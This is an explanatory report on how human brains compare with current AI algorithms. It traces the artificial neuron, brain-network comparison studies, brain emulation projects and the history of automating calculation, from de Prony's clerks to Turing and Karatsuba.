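# The automation of cognitive tasks and how human brains compare with current algorithms

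## Background on cognitive tasks, algorithms and brains

A cognitive task is work that consists of processing information, such as adding a column of numbers, planning a route or judging an argument. Automating such a task means having a machine do it well enough that no person has to. Machines have taken over many cognitive tasks since the first mechanical calculators. People often summarize the result by saying that machines now do much of what used to count as thinking, that the human brain is still more complex than any algorithm, and that the gap is closing.

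Writers who compare human brains with current algorithms make different claims, and a reader could accept any one of them and reject the others. Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, wrote about likeness, saying that artificial intelligence (AI) systems are nothing like human brains, "yet". *How far is brain-inspired artificial intelligence away from brain?* describes the brain as "the most complex and efficient non-artificial intelligent system known to humans". Richard Granger, in an older chapter for the OECD, compared abilities. AI systems at that time beat people at narrow tasks like playing games and recommending products, but did much worse at reasoning, lifelong learning and common sense.

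The claim involves three questions. The first is whether the machine does the task as well as a person, and the difference in results is the performance gap. The second is whether the machine needs more data, energy or computation to reach the same result, which is the efficiency gap. The third is whether the brain is more complex than the machine, regardless of what either can do, which is the structural gap.

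A machine can outdo the brain in both performance and efficiency on a task while being structurally much simpler. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than almost anyone, and it can run on a small solar cell. Its circuits are far less intricate than a brain, but multiplying well doesn't require that complexity.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the leading current systems use at least as much computation as a human brain and far more data. It reasons that if they used those resources as well as the brain does, they would already be superhuman, so the brain must have better algorithms for some things. The brain's algorithms are not better for everything, since many language models can take in 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them, which no person can do. Size alone also does not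 determine what a brain can do. Stone points out that a bee manages complex tasks with a tiny fraction of a person's nerve cells.

One gap can therefore close while another does not. Training a larger system on more text, for example, may narrow the performance gap while widening the efficiency gap.

### The basic terms

An algorithm is a finite set of exact steps that turns an input into an output. Long multiplication is an algorithm, and a pupil who follows its steps gets the right answer even without understanding why they work. The program that runs a trained AI system can be quite short, and most of the system's behaviour depends on a huge store of numbers learned in training, not written by hand. For these systems, this report therefore uses "algorithm" to mean the program together with its learned numbers. Comparing the brain with the program alone would make the brain's advantage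 look larger than it is.

A neuron is a nerve cell, and a synapse is a connection through which one neuron influences another. When a hand touches a hot pan, neurons with endings in the skin send impulses to the spinal cord. Synapses there pass the signal to other neurons, which make the arm muscles pull the hand away.

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple calculating units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units and passes a number on. The software that groups a phone's photographs by face is a common example. A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, most of which are the strengths of the connections between units. Changing them can change the network's output for the same input.

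Training sets a network's parameters. A training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Using the trained network, which engineers call inference, calculates outputs without changing the parameters. A spam filter, for example, is trained on messages that people have already marked as junk or not, and it performs inference each time a new message arrives. People keep learning as they work. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) observe in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that a physician improves with every patient, while most deployed AI systems learn nothing from experience until their developers train a successor.

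A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to answer questions, reason and act. This further training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the network receives no example answers to copy, only rewards based on how well its attempts turn out. For example, developers can reward a chess program for winning games against itself, or a language model for writing code that passes a test.

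A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as 2.5 times 4.1. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does in a second. A person with pencil and paper needs several seconds to do one, while an ordinary phone does many billions in that time.

As of December 2026, AI systems can write and debug working software, pass professional examinations, produce images and video from written descriptions, solve open problems in mathematics and predict the structure of almost any known protein. They are worse at handling physical objects. According to Zador and colleagues, no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.

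### From the nerve cell to the artificial neuron

The calculating unit in all these networks comes from an attempt to describe real nerve cells. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, began with the observation that a neuron either sends an impulse or does not, and that stimulation beyond the threshold does not produce a different kind of impulse. Firing can therefore represent "true" and silence "false", so a network of neurons can work out combinations of true and false statements.

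To get that far, they had to simplify the neuron. In their model, the wiring never changes. The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse, a little over half a millisecond, so time moves in equal steps. A neuron fires if a fixed number of its excitatory synapses were active on the previous step. That number doesn't depend on the neuron's history or on where the synapses sit on the cell. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing.

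These few rules go a long way. Take a neuron with two inputs. If one active input is enough, the neuron computes "A or B"; if it needs both, it computes "A and B". Make B inhibitory and the result is "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of such units can represent any statement that combines a finite number of earlier events in these ways, as long as the statement comes out false when every input is silent. (A neuron with no input has nothing to make it fire.)

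McCulloch and Pitts used a sensory illusion as their worked example. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment leaves a brief feeling of heat, while one that stays there just feels cold. They designed a small network that reproduces this illusion. Its "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. Its "cold" neuron fires only if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps.

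McCulloch and Pitts knew that a neuron's threshold drifts with its chemistry and that learning changes nervous tissue permanently. Their model, which could compute but had no means of learning, replaced a changing network with a fictitious, unchanging one that behaves identically. They wrote that neither of them considered this equivalence "a factual explanation".

Learning came from elsewhere. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine whose connections had adjustable strengths. With that addition the unit took its modern form:

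y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the input numbers. Each w is a weight, which corresponds to the strength of a synapse. The bias, b, corresponds to the threshold, and f is a simple function that represents firing. The weights and the bias are the unit's parameters.

Suppose a unit computes whether someone should take an umbrella. Its inputs are whether there are dark clouds (1 for yes, 0 for no), the forecast chance of rain, and whether the trip is by car (1 or 0). The weights are 2, 3 and −4, the bias is −1.5, and f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With dark clouds, a 60 per cent chance of rain and a journey on foot, the sum is 2 + 1.8 − 1.5 = 2.3, so the output is 2.3, which means taking the umbrella. By car, the sum drops to −1.7 and the output is zero. Training would adjust the three weights and the bias until the outputs matched what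 sensible people do.

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) states that the 1943 model already had the main characteristics of today's unit. This is a fair description of how the unit adds up its inputs and applies a threshold, but less so of how it learns. The unit is still a drastic simplification of a real neuron. Stone explains that its output depends only on its current inputs, whereas the voltage across a real neuron's membrane changes continuously and depends on recent inputs.

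### How AI and neuroscience diverged

A January 2026 report, also called *NeuroAI and Beyond*, describes two rival camps in early AI. One wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols and saw little use for neuroscience. The other, the connectionists, modelled their systems on the brain and emphasised learning from experience. The rule-based approach did better at first, but connectionism now dominates, even as its networks have less and less to do with biology.

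Researchers borrowed most directly from the brain when they designed algorithms for vision. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex details, beginning with lines. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed a network with similar layers, the neocognitron, and its descendants, convolutional networks, became the standard tool for recognising objects in pictures. Fukushima departed from the biology by applying identical copies of each detector all over the image, although Hubel and Wiesel had recorded cells whose preferred regions differed in size and shape. This change was useful because the copies share their weights, which leaves far fewer parameters to train.

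The training method moved further from the brain. When a network with many layers produces a wrong output, the training program has to work out how much each connection contributed to the error. Backpropagation does this by starting from the error at the output and calculating backwards, layer by layer, how much each connection's weight contributed. The program then adjusts every weight in proportion. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published an influential paper on the method in 1986, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) notes that the idea did not come directly from neuroscience. Stone reports general agreement that backpropagation is implausible as an account of how brains learn. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) acknowledges that nobody knows the precise rule by which living synapses change.

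Researchers disagree about how much AI owes to neuroscience overall. Zador and colleagues trace all of AI's major leaps to it, including attention, the core operation of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. For each word, the network calculates how much weight to give to the other words around it. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* disputes this history, arguing that attention did not come from the study of brain circuits, and that reinforcement learning has its roots in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, and was linked to dopamine signals in the brain only later. Renato Duarte, in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), also concludes that the machinery behind AI's recent achievements owes surprisingly little to neuroscience.

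The sceptics have the stronger case on recent systems. Zador and colleagues are right about the artificial neuron and layered vision, which clearly have biological sources. For attention, they can cite only the general principle that a brain must devote its resources selectively to what matters, and an engineer could not work out from that principle which calculation to write. They are also arguing for a research programme in brain-inspired AI, which gives them some reason to be generous in crediting neuroscience.

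Neuroscience and AI had begun to separate well before language models became famous. In 2017, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues wrote in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that collaboration between the fields had become less common. This is partly because digital computers allow operations that biological networks do not readily perform, as The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out, and engineers can use these operations without waiting for someone to find them in a brain. AI also advances at the speed of its hardware, while neuroscience moves slowly.

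Neuroscientists now use artificial neural networks as models of the brain, with some success at predicting how neurons in the visual system respond to a picture. But a network that predicts these responses well may not process the picture the way the brain does. InternetUA reported in November 2026 that researchers at York University had run the comparison in reverse and found that recorded neurons were much worse at predicting activity inside the networks.

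## What it means for a machine to replicate a cognitive function

A machine can replicate a human ability by producing the same results, by following the same procedure, or by working through the same physical mechanism. For example, if a shop assistant adds up a bill on paper, a cash register that prints the correct total produces the same results. A robot that wrote the prices in a column, added the digits from right to left and carried the tens would also follow the same procedure. To share the mechanism, the robot would need parts that work like the assistant's neurons.

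The neuroscientist David Marr drew similar distinctions in *Vision* (1982). Marr thought a full explanation of any information-processing system must cover three levels. The computational level is what the system works out and why. A cash register adds, and addition suits shops because the order of the goods doesn't change the bill and buying nothing costs nothing. The algorithmic level is how the system represents its inputs and what steps it takes. A register might store prices in decimal or binary digits, and its rules for carrying would differ. The implementation level is the physical machinery, which could be gear wheels, transistors or nerve cells.

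Devices can add using different steps, and the same steps can run on cogs or silicon. This is why engineers have been able to reproduce many of the brain's results while ignoring how it gets them.

Even showing that a machine produces the same results as a person is hard, because testers can only try some of the possible inputs. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. The classifier learned to detect snow, so it would pass any test made of similar photographs but would mistake a husky in snow for a wolf.

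### Functions, tasks and jobs

A cognitive function is a general capacity of the mind, such as memory, attention or planning, and most cognitive tasks draw on several. A job combines many tasks and usually adds responsibility for the outcome. A pharmacist who checks a prescription uses arithmetic to work out the dose, memory to recall which drugs interact, and attention to notice that two patients share a surname. Software can take over the dose check without having anything like the pharmacist's attention. The pharmacist still has a job, because someone has to advise customers and answer for mistakes.

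In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. Bookkeeping and calculation were routine cognitive tasks. Medical diagnosis, legal writing and managing other people were nonroutine, because people who do them well can't fully state the rules they follow. The economists predicted that computers would replace people at routine tasks and make them more productive at nonroutine ones. American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the prediction. As computers spread, labour moved from routine work to nonroutine cognitive work, and it moved fastest in the industries that computerised fastest.

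The distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks rested on the assumption that a programmer has to write the rules down. Training removes that requirement, because a network can learn a procedure that nobody can state. Language models now draft legal documents and suggest diagnoses, so calling a task "nonroutine" no longer means that machines cannot do it. The distinction between a task and a job has held up better. A model that drafts contracts automates part of a lawyer's work, and how much of the job remains depends on the other tasks in it.

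### Turing's test and Block's table

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed a test based only on results, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He offered this test to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss. The philosopher Ned Block reads the proposal as a definition of intelligence meant for both people and machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the name "Turing Test" now sometimes refers to this stronger idea, that certain behaviour logically guarantees a mind.

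A pocket calculator would do badly at Turing's game, partly because it is too good at sums. In one of Turing's sample exchanges the judge asks for 34,957 plus 70,764. The reply comes after about thirty seconds and is 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. A machine that has to pass for a person must sometimes be slow and mistaken. The calculator therefore replicates correct arithmetic, which is what most users want, without replicating human arithmetic. Its procedure partly resembles a pupil's, since it also works through digits and carries, though usually in a binary code. Its mechanism has nothing in common with a brain's. (A language model adds in a different way again, which the next section describes.)

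Language models do much better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute versions of the game, and judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular character. *Brain-AI convergence* starts from results like this and examines whether the similarity extends beyond conversation.

Block had argued decades earlier that it need not. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that can converse sensibly for an hour by looking up each reply. Its programmers first list every possible typed conversation that fits into an hour, then store those in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types an opening remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and types the next line. When the judge answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is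 up.

The machine would answer as sensibly as its programmers without working anything out. Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own and only relays theirs. If that is right, intelligence depends on how behaviour is produced as well as on whether it is sensible. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a blog post, defends such tests but calls this possibility of pure memorisation the best argument against them.

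Block held that many kinds of inner process can count as intelligent, including ones that differ from human procedures, but that looking answers up in a table does not. He imagined people meeting Martians who trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from human ones. Block thought it would be chauvinistic to conclude from this that the Martians are stupid.

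The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, which means that each extra character roughly doubles the number of sensible texts. If the judge types only 300 characters in the whole conversation, or three or four sentences, there are about 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, sensible things the judge might have typed. The table needs an entry for each, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

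Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the table is a computer program, so a program could in principle pass a test of fixed length. The table is infeasible because its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Anyone who thinks that computers can never pass must therefore show that every program, like the table, needs an impossible amount of resources.

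Block was attacking a definition, so the size of his table doesn't refute him. If someone defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible answers, one conceivable machine that gives them without intelligence refutes the definition, even if nobody could build it. But the table's size does mean that the test can still provide evidence of intelligence. In the actual universe, a machine that talks sensibly for an hour can't be reading from Block's table, so it must be doing something cleverer. Hanoch Ben-Yami challenged the argument itself in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, claiming that the machine's shortcomings lie in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. On that view, a behaviourist can agree that the machine isn't intelligent.

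Current language models are not Block's machine. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which is far too little to hold his table of conversations. Models do memorise some passages word for word, but they also reply sensibly to messages that nobody has written before, so they must use regularities in language and in what it describes. Conversation alone can't show whether a brain uses the same regularities, because that is a question about procedure.

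### How researchers compare a network with a brain

Researchers compare activity inside human brains with activity inside neural networks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviewed 25 studies, 22 of which used the same basic method, an encoding model. In this method, researchers show the same material to people and to a network, then measure how well they can predict the people's brain activity from the network's internal activity.

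Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* with seven multimodal models, which take in video, sound and text together. The brain data came from four volunteers who had watched six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as an indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner took a reading of the whole brain every 1.49 seconds. A standard atlas divides the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, into 1,000 patches, so each reading became 1,000 numbers. Zhang and colleagues averaged these over the four volunteers.

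They then ran the same episodes, with subtitles, through each model. At four depths in the network they recorded the activity of the units, and they compressed these recordings into 2,048 numbers for each scanner reading. Next they fitted a linear map for each patch of cortex:

predicted response = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₀₄₈x₂₀₄₈

The x's are the numbers from the model, and the β's are weights. The fitting program calculates weights that keep the squared prediction errors small over the first five seasons, with a penalty for large weights because they tend to pick up chance patterns. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so the program pairs each moment in the model with the scanner reading two steps, or about three seconds, later.

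To test the fitted weights, Zhang and colleagues used them to predict the responses to the sixth season's episodes, correlated the predictions with the actual readings, and averaged the correlations over the 1,000 patches. A score of 1 would mean that predictions and readings rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 that they are unrelated.

The seven models scored between 0.337 and 0.381. A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 14 per cent of the variation in a patch's response. This figure understates the likeness, because fMRI readings contain noise that even a perfect model of the brain could not predict. The signal is real, and the models ranked in almost the same order for each volunteer.

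Model size made little difference. All seven models fell within this narrow range, although they varied from 3 billion to about 100 billion parameters. The input mattered more. Three of the models scored about 0.25 when they received only the subtitles, and between 0.36 and 0.38 when they also received picture and sound. In every model, the best predictions came from layers a quarter to halfway through the network. The last layers prepare the model's own output, so it's not surprising that they are less similar to the brain activity of someone watching television.

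Zhang and colleagues also found no reliable relation between a model's score and its performance on three public benchmarks. Seven models are too few to rule out a relation, especially as four belong to the same Qwen family, and earlier studies found that more capable language models predicted brain activity better. But a model can evidently become more capable without becoming measurably more brain-like. Two of the Qwen models differ only in the training they received after learning to predict, and their scores were nearly identical.

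### Whether prediction amounts to understanding

Researchers choose a linear map because a sufficiently flexible one could learn to predict brain activity from the raw pixels, and they would then learn nothing about the network in between. A linear map can only weight and add what the network has already computed.

A network can score well at predicting brain activity without processing an episode the way the brain does. Both respond to the same episode, so anything that both register, such as a face on the screen or a burst of laughter, improves the prediction. The score therefore shows that the two contain some of the same information, but they may have extracted it by quite different steps. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) collects evidence that the score can miss such differences. For instance, two models may predict every brain region about equally well while only one reproduces the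 relationships between regions.

Controlling neural activity is a harder test of a model than predicting it. In *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute compared leading models of the monkey visual system that had seemed to predict neural activity equally well. They used the models to design images that should drive neurons to chosen levels of firing, then showed these images to monkeys while recording from the neurons. The models differed in how well their images produced the chosen levels.

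Zhang and colleagues instead switched off the models' internal features that best matched the brain's responses. One model's accuracy on a test of audio and visual reasoning fell by almost ten percentage points, far more than when they switched off comparable features. The other two models' accuracy hardly fell. Networks can therefore differ in how much they need the features that resemble brain activity.

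In the same study, Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the models by borrowing the brain's organisation. They gave each of three models a small add-on module for each of seven large networks of the human cortex, and trained each module on questions about scenes that had most engaged its network. Accuracy rose in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and in 14 of them it was higher than with modules that had started from random values. But those modules had not gone through the first round of training, so the benefit may come from the extra training alone and not from the brain's division of labour. The researchers acknowledge this and propose a comparison with modules trained on some other grouping of the same questions.

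These doubts have become more pressing because teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on foundation models of the brain. These large networks learn from huge collections of brain recordings much as language models learn from text. Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building them in 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault on whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

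The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* describes models that generalise, at least partly, to new species, brain regions and tasks. This is encouraging because it suggests that neural activity follows general rules that a machine can learn, though people may not be able to extract them from the machine. However, The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* cites a transformer that learned to predict the motion of simulated planets without discovering the laws that govern it. Astronomers similarly predicted the planets' positions for a thousand years using a wrong theory, in which the planets moved on circles upon circles.

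An essay in The Transmitter proposes that scientists treat a trained network as a model organism, like a fruit fly, and experiment on it, since they did not design its internal mechanisms and often don't know what they are. Prediction scores seem most useful for choosing which networks to study this way. Researchers would still need the experiments to find out whether a high-scoring network's procedure is anything like the brain's.

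In August 2026, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues warned in *The digital sphinx* that lifelike results can be misleading. They connected the wiring diagram of a roundworm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. Signals from the body's senses went into the worm's wiring, and a separate artificial network was trained by reinforcement learning to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, although a worm has no legs and its neurons never evolved to control any. They called the result "biologically meaningless". The walking came from training, but an observer who saw only the walking might have credited the wiring.

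### Copying the brain directly

Some researchers would rather copy the mechanism. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reserves the word "emulation" for a program whose behaviour comes from recreating the brain's internal architecture. It calls a program that matches only the behaviour a "simulation", although neuroscientists also use this word for detailed models of neurons. By this standard, a language model is not a digital brain, even if it sounds human.

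An emulation needs a wiring diagram, or connectome, which lists the neurons and the synapses between them. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published one for the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Researchers cut a brain into about 7,000 thin slices and photographed them with electron microscopes. Software then traced each neuron from slice to slice, and hundreds of people corrected its mistakes.

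Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this diagram into a working model in the same year. They represented each neuron by a single voltage that rises with incoming signals, leaks away over time, and sets off an impulse when it reaches a threshold. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the model's predictions about which neurons take part. Here the wiring did help explain the behaviour, because nobody had trained the model to produce it.

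The model nevertheless depends on guesses. As *Connectomes* explains, the diagram does not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, so modellers infer this from the chemical the neuron probably releases. It also does not show how strong each connection is, so they estimate that by counting synapses. The model gives each neuron a single voltage, which leaves out what happens along its branches. The model also stays in one state, whereas in a living brain, chemicals such as dopamine constantly change how circuits behave, and learning changes the circuits themselves.

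The largest mammalian wiring diagram that includes recordings of the same neurons' activity covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The MICrONS project published it in April 2025. Its researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same tissue, which held more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. They can therefore compare what a neuron responds to with what it connects to, which an anatomical diagram alone doesn't allow. However, the cube is only about one five-hundredth of the mouse's brain, and many of the fibres that enter it come from cells outside. A human brain has a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres.

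The largest brain simulations include far more circuitry than anyone has mapped. In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese collaborators reported a model of the entire mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. Its neurons have branches and realistic electrical properties, but its synapses do not change with learning, and it lacks the chemical signals that shift a brain from one state to another. No complete wiring diagram of a mouse cortex exists, so the researchers used statistics to fill in most of the individual connections.

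In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2024), Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics processors. Their network had 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron, while common estimates for a real brain start at around 100 trillion. They based the wiring on brain scans, which show thick bundles of fibres but not individual synapses. The model reproduced the slow rise and fall of blood-flow signals in a resting brain and responded to a simple visual task. It can't hold a conversation, which a language model with far fewer units can do easily.

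Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, recalls that Europe's billion-euro Human Brain Project set out to simulate rodent and human brains in detail, and that its founder, Henry Markram, lost the leadership in 2015 after a revolt among neuroscientists. Mineault blames poor management and overpromising, but also the project's purely computational approach. The simulations needed detailed measurements that the project never intended to collect, and many of the tools for making them did not exist. Reviewers of one of the project's recent papers judged the results solid, but thought that a much smaller part of the model would probably have produced them.

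Newer projects put more effort into data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on recordings that scientists will collect over five years, although critics question whether it is feasible or would be useful. The model would learn to match the brain's activity without copying its wiring. On emulation itself, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years, and that human emulation might come within our lifetime. The forecast for small animals is plausible, given the fly's wiring diagram and the success of Shiu's model. But a faithful copy would also need the strength of each synapse and the effects of the brain's chemistry, and nobody has yet measured these across a whole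 brain, even a fly's.

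## Calculation, the first cognitive task to be automated

People spent more than a century dividing calculation into smaller and smaller pieces before machines took much of it over. In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to produce tables to celebrate the new metric system. The tables required about 200,000 logarithms, each to at least 14 decimal places. According to Daston's *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, de Prony had read Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker performs one small operation, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way.

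De Prony divided the staff into three tiers. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people trained in algebra turned the formulas into numbers and instructions. Seventy or eighty clerks, who knew only elementary arithmetic, then did millions of additions and subtractions.

Clerks could do this work because the method of differences let them avoid multiplication. For example, the differences between the square numbers 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 1, 3, 5 and 7, which increase by 2 each time. A clerk who has reached 16 adds 2 to the last difference, 7, to get 9, then adds 9 to 16 to get the next square, 25. Repeating the two additions gives 36. The differences between logarithms never follow such a constant pattern, but over a short stretch, a formula whose differences do can match the logarithms very closely. The middle tier worked out the starting numbers for each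 stretch.

*Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables* explains that each sheet had 100 lines, of which the middle tier filled in the first and the clerks filled in the other 99. A clerk did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, usually without knowing the theory behind them. De Prony also thought that the least intelligent clerks produced the sheets with the fewest errors. This was an employer's impression rather than a measurement, but it had a great effect on the English mathematician Charles Babbage, who reasoned that if mindless workers were this reliable, a mindless machine could replace them.

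Babbage also knew how often tables contained mistakes. In 1821 he and the astronomer John Herschel checked astronomical tables that two people had calculated separately. Swade's *Automatic Computation* describes this episode as the usual starting point for histories of automatic computing. Babbage designed the Difference Engine to carry out the method of differences with gear wheels, but he never finished a full-sized one. De Prony's tables were never published in full.

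### Human computers

Until the mid-twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person. Edwin Dunkin became one at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, aged seventeen. He spent his first day, from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., filling in a printed form that divided the calculation of Mercury's position into steps. The observatory had earlier paid people around Britain to compute at home for the *Nautical Almanac*, a book of tables for navigators. One person calculated each month's figures, an "anti-computer" calculated them again, and a "comparer" looked for differences.

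Granger writes that computers have always outperformed people at large-scale numeric calculation. This is true of electronic computers, but mechanical calculators took a long time to overtake people. Thomas de Colmar invented the first commercially successful one in 1820, but only about 500 had been sold by 1865. In 1928 the *Almanac*'s office estimated that calculating the Moon's positions with a rented punched-card machine would cost £607, compared with £500 a year by the old method, and would require staff to punch twelve million figures onto cards.

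The new methods eventually cut costs by at least a fifth, but they needed far more planning. The superintendent, Leslie Comrie, complained that he used to tell one man to "Do the Moon Transit" and receive the finished pages months later. With machines, the same job took six or seven people and 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Georges Bolle, who introduced punched cards at a French railway, had "First organize, then mechanize" as his motto.

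Daston argues that historians have focused too much on de Prony's clerks and too little on the middle tier, the algebraists. The algebraists turned a hard formula into thousands of additions that left the clerks nothing to decide. Gear wheels can't exercise judgement, so someone has to remove the need for it before a machine can do the calculation.

### Turing's analysis of a person calculating

In 1936 Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers* worked out exactly what such a procedure requires. It imagines a person calculating on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. The person can use only a finite number of different symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look almost identical. Turing assumed, for much the same reason, that the number of states of mind that matter to the work is also finite. The person can also take in only a few squares at a time. Turing pointed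 out that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.

Each step then depends only on the current state of mind and the symbols in view. The person may change a symbol, look at a nearby square and enter a new state of mind. A finite table can list what to do in every case, and a machine can follow the table.

To add one to a number, for example, start at the last digit. If it is 9, write 0, move one square to the left and repeat. Otherwise, raise it by one and stop, counting a blank as 0. For 1,299, this turns both 9s into 0s and the 2 into a 3, which gives 1,300. These rules work for numbers of any length.

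Turing argued that a person doing a calculation could stop after any step and leave a note saying how to continue. Someone else could then pick up the work, so the note must contain everything that matters to the calculation. The table can therefore use the note in place of the person's private state of mind. Turing also showed that a single machine could carry out any such table if it received the table as part of its input, which is why one computer can run many programs. His analysis covers people who follow fixed rules, and it leaves open whether tasks such as judging an argument work that way.

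### Multiplying two ten-digit numbers

The school method for multiplying 3,141,592,653 by 2,718,281,828 starts with the last digit of the second number, 8, and multiplies it by each digit of the first, from right to left. 8 × 3 is 24, so we write 4 and carry 2. 8 × 5 is 40, plus the 2 makes 42, so we write 2 and carry 4. After ten such products, the first row is 25,132,741,224. The other nine digits each produce a row, shifted one more place to the left, and the sum of the ten rows is 8,539,734,219,628,209,684.

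Long multiplication of two 10-digit numbers takes 10 × 10 = 100 single-digit multiplications, plus nearly 200 small additions for the carries and the final sum. For two n-digit numbers, it takes n² single-digit multiplications, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work.

De Prony's clerks give a rough idea of human speed. If they worked ten hours a day, they did an addition about every 36 seconds, or two or three seconds per digit. At two seconds a step, a person would take ten minutes to do the 300 steps above, if nothing went wrong. An ordinary processor does the whole multiplication in about a billionth of a second, roughly 600 billion times faster.

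The processor saves time by doing simple steps simultaneously, not by doing fewer of them. It works in binary, where the numbers are longer, and a common design computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 one-digit products. But multiplying by a binary digit only means copying a number or writing zeros, and separate circuits compute all the products at once, while a person has to compute them one after another.

A better algorithm also helps. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, a Russian student, found a way to avoid some of the n² products. Split each number into a left half and a right half, so that the first is 100,000a + b and the second is 100,000c + d. The school method needs the four products ac, ad, bc and bd. Karatsuba noticed that it needs ad and bc only as a sum, and that

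ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd

Three multiplications therefore replace four. Applying the trick again to each half, and to their halves, reduces the number of steps to roughly n^1.58. The saving is small for ten digits but large for thousands.

### The speed of human behaviour

People are also slow at tasks other than arithmetic. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

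A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, that is 10 bits per second. Typists depend on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

Slow fingers could explain that result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The record holder for memorising binary digits memorised 1,467 in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. The record for memorising a shuffled deck of cards corresponds to about 18 bits per second.

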